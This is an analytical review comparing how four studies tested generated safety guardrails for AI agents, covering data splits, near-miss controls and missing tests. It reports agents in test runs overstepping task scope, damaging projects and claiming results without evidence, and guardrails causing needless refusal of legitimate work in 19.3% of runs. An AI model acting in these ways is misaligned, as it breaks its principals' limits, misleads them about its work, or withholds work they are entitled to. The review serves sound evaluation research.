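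Dai and Wang split AgentGuard's data by task before writing any rules. They started from 642 confirmed failures of coding agents. These came from *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which extracted 47 workflow patterns and 128 types of action from 400 failures reported by users. One pattern is to run a command, see it fail, fix the problem and run it again. One action is to save a result without overwriting an existing file. *ABTest* combined compatible patterns and actions into 647 tasks, all set in copies of Click, a Python library.

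The 642 failures covered 382 of those tasks. Dai and Wang used 461 failures from 282 tasks to write 15 guardrails, and kept the other 100 tasks for testing. No task appeared in both sets, but there are only 47 patterns, with an average of at least eight tasks each, so nearly every test task probably shared a pattern with a task used to write the guardrails. A good result supports the claim that the guardrails work on new tasks of familiar kinds in the same project. Holding out whole patterns, or testing in a second project, would have supported a broader claim.

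The evaluation ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on each test task three times with the guardrails and three times without, for 600 runs in all. A run counted as abnormal if, for example, the agent exceeded the scope of the task, damaged the project or claimed a result it had no evidence for.

| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal run | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Injected problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
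| All legitimate work done | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused | 0% | 19.3% |
| Task completed successfully | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Dai and Wang counted a run as successful only if it handled the injected problem correctly, completed all the legitimate work and showed no abnormal behaviour. Their confidence intervals account for the repeated runs of each task. The share of abnormal runs fell by 42 percentage points, with an interval of 33 to 52, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

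*World2Rules* tested its rules on 38 separate runway scenarios. Twenty-eight were real incidents, including a 2023 near-collision at JFK airport in New York, and the researchers constructed the other ten. People wrote out the facts of each scenario by hand, so the models that prepared the training data couldn't introduce their own errors into the test. The paper doesn't mention checking whether any of the 28 real incidents were also in the 300 training reports. They could overlap, because both came from public records of aviation accidents and incidents.

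The 38 scenarios provided 44 unsafe examples and 44 safe ones. The rules caught 39 of the unsafe examples and flagged none of the safe ones, for an F1 of 94.0%. Rules that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%. Running the logic program once on all the extracted data, without the step-by-step filtering, gave an F1 of 50.8%. Using more reports mainly reduced misses. Recall rose from 36.4% with ten reports to 88.6% with 300, while precision stayed at or near 100%.

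### Safe cases that could expose a rule as too broad

The safe code traces in AutoSpec's evaluation were only partly suitable as near misses. GPT-5.1-Codex wrote them from prompts that asked for harmless operations resembling the unsafe categories. But according to Ma and colleagues, the prompts were also meant to "avoid triggering security predicates". AutoSpec's rules consist of predicates, so a trace that triggers none of them is unlikely to be flagged, however they are combined. Testers of the keyword rule would have the same problem if they asked for safe commands that didn't contain `rm -rf`.

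Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the safe traces as "deliberately stressing false positives". That is partly right. The expert rules flagged 31 of these traces, so the generator can't always have avoided the rules' predicates. AutoSpec reduced the 31 false positives to two. But the generator's instructions tended to remove the features that a near miss should keep, so those two may understate how often the rules would flag harmless scripts in real use.

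*AIR* has the best near misses of the four evaluations, including 50 safe household tasks, five for each of ten hazards, that closely follow the steps of dangerous tasks. For example, one dangerous task is to put a fork in a microwave, and the safe version replaces the fork with a potato. The system flagged none of the 50 safe tasks.

That result applies to rules that developers wrote by hand to detect incidents after they happened. The paper reports no such test of the generated guardrails, which block plans in advance. The researchers found that some of the incident rules GPT-5 wrote were too specific and others too abstract. A rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave could miss other dangerous objects. A rule that a microwave may cause a fire doesn't identify any dangerous behaviour and could flag the potato as well. The near misses would have been well suited to exposing the second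 fault in generated rules.

*AIR* also reports no false alarms on 35 safe browser tasks. The agent completed only eight of them, and in the other 27 it may have failed before reaching a step that would have tested a rule. With no false alarms in eight cases, the false positive rate could still be as high as 31%.

For AgentGuard, the main safe cases are the legitimate steps in each test task. Each of the 100 tasks also contained one injected problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent was supposed to deal with that problem and finish whatever work was still safe and possible. It needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs with the guardrails, and in none without them. Dai and Wang identify this as the main fault the guardrails introduced.

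The share of runs in which the agent did all the legitimate work fell by 7 percentage points, which Dai and Wang note was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the guardrails could still be interfering considerably with legitimate work.

Every task had an injected problem, so the test can't measure how often the guardrails interfere when nothing is wrong. Running each task again without the injected step would measure this, and the two versions of each task would form a near-miss pair.

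The 69% rate of abnormal runs without guardrails isn't an estimate for ordinary use either, because all 100 test tasks came from the 382 that had already made at least one agent misbehave. In the original study, Dai and colleagues ran the same agent and model once on each of the 647 tasks and confirmed 119 anomalies, or about 18 per 100 runs. They reviewed by hand only the runs that automatic checks had flagged, so differences in reviewing probably also explain part of the gap.

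World2Rules had no false positives on its 44 safe examples, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6.6%. At a busy airport, where nearly all traffic is normal, even a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms in every 10,000 routine scenes. The researchers already had a large source of routine traffic records, so running the finished rules on scenes they hadn't used for learning would have been a natural extra test.

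### Unsafe cases in another form

None of the four papers describes a test with paraphrased unsafe cases. The collections contain some variety, but variety across incidents doesn't show how a rule responds when only the route to the harm changes. In AutoSpec's example, the rule about network calls missed a script that reached the network through a separate process, which suggests that such a test would be useful.

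AgentGuard and AIR have the advantage of running agents with the rules in place. If an agent meets a guardrail and tries another way of doing the task, the test will record any harm that results. In AgentGuard's evaluation, 33 of the 100 tasks had abnormal runs both with and without guardrails. However, live runs test only the routes that the agent chooses. AutoSpec and World2Rules classify recorded or hand-written cases, so their tests can't show how an agent or a pilot would respond to the rule.

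The facts available to a rule can also limit which variants it can catch. World2Rules works from what the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center calls essentially a snapshot of vehicles and their movements. An aircraft crossing a runway may be safe if the landing aircraft is still far away, but in danger if the landing aircraft is about to touch down. Both scenes could produce the same two facts, that one aircraft is landing on the runway and another is crossing it, and no rule could then tell the scenes apart.

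The test in *World2Rules* was unlikely to expose this limit. To check the hand-written facts, the researchers wrote their own set of rules using the same 13 predicates, and those rules classified every test example correctly. This confirmed that the predicates could express all the scenarios, but it also means that the test contained no danger they couldn't describe.

### What would have counted against the rules

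World2Rules applies the strictest standard during discovery, because one routine example is enough to rule out a set of rules. The standard is weaker in practice, since the program can remove the example instead. None of the four papers describes a threshold for rejecting the rules that was set before the final test.

AutoSpec uses its target F1 of 0.95 to decide when to stop searching, rather than as a pass mark for the final test. The household run hit the five-round limit without reaching the target. In the final test, the main result that could have counted against AutoSpec was scoring lower than the expert rules. This was a real possibility, since the version without logic learning scored 0.480 on code, below the experts' 0.698. But comparing F1 scores can't show whether the rules miss too many dangers for a particular use.

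AgentGuard could also have failed its comparison. With the guardrails, abnormal behaviour disappeared from 41 tasks and appeared in only three that had been free of it. This is good evidence that the 15 guardrails together reduce abnormal behaviour on tasks of this kind.

Dai and Wang's evaluation is much weaker evidence about any one guardrail, because it breaks down the effects only by five groups of guardrails. The group for running commands and recovering from errors helped most often, 120 times, while the group for files and reports did harm 29 times. A bad rule could go unnoticed in a helpful group. To check the rule that forbids changing a failing test, for example, the researchers would need a task in which the test is wrong and the user asks the agent to correct it. A refusal would show that the rule's exception for such requests doesn't work.

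The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the guardrails' content from the effect of having any rules at all. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rule files for Claude Code on 58 programming tasks. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either rules chosen by experts or rule files picked at random from the internet. They suggest that the presence of rules may simply make the agent work more carefully.

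The evidence for that effect is modest. All seven kinds of rule file beat the run without rules, but that single run was the baseline for every comparison. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without any rules, which leaves a much smaller gap. They also measured programming success, not safety. A general increase in care would have to be very large to explain AgentGuard's 42-point drop. Even so, a third group of runs with 15 unrelated rules would have shown how much of the drop depends on the guardrails' content.

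Another weakness is that AgentGuard's reviewers could tell which runs had guardrails, because the instructions appeared in the records. Three people judged every run independently and agreed closely (kappa = 0.87), but they could still have shared an expectation that the guarded runs would be better. Removing the guardrail text before review would have reduced this risk, although the agent's remarks might still have revealed some of the guarded runs.

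### The four evaluations side by side

| | AutoSpec | AgentGuard | AIR | World2Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closest to the discovery data | Traces from the same risk categories | New tasks in the same software project | The same tasks that produced the guardrails | Other runway incidents |
| Near-miss controls | Safe scripts resembling unsafe ones, but meant to avoid the predicates | Legitimate steps in tasks that also contain a problem | 50 matched household tasks, run only with hand-written rules | 44 safe examples, not described as near misses |
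| Paraphrased unsafe cases | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Unit of the split | Task, at random, in the 70/30 test | Task | No split in the three-round test | Scenario |
| Size of the test | 30% of 291 traces | 100 tasks, three runs with guardrails and three without | 250 tasks in each of three rounds | 38 scenarios with 88 examples |
| Main result | F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household tasks | Abnormal runs down from 69.0% to 26.7%, needless refusals up from 0% to 19.3% | Incidents down from 129 to 2 | 39 of 44 dangers caught, no false alarms |
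| Result that would have counted against the rules | A lower score than the expert rules | No drop in abnormal runs | Known incidents recurring | Missed dangers or false alarms in the new scenarios |
| Most useful missing test | Whole risk categories held out | The same tasks without the injected problem | Generated guardrails on new hazards and near misses | Many more routine scenes |
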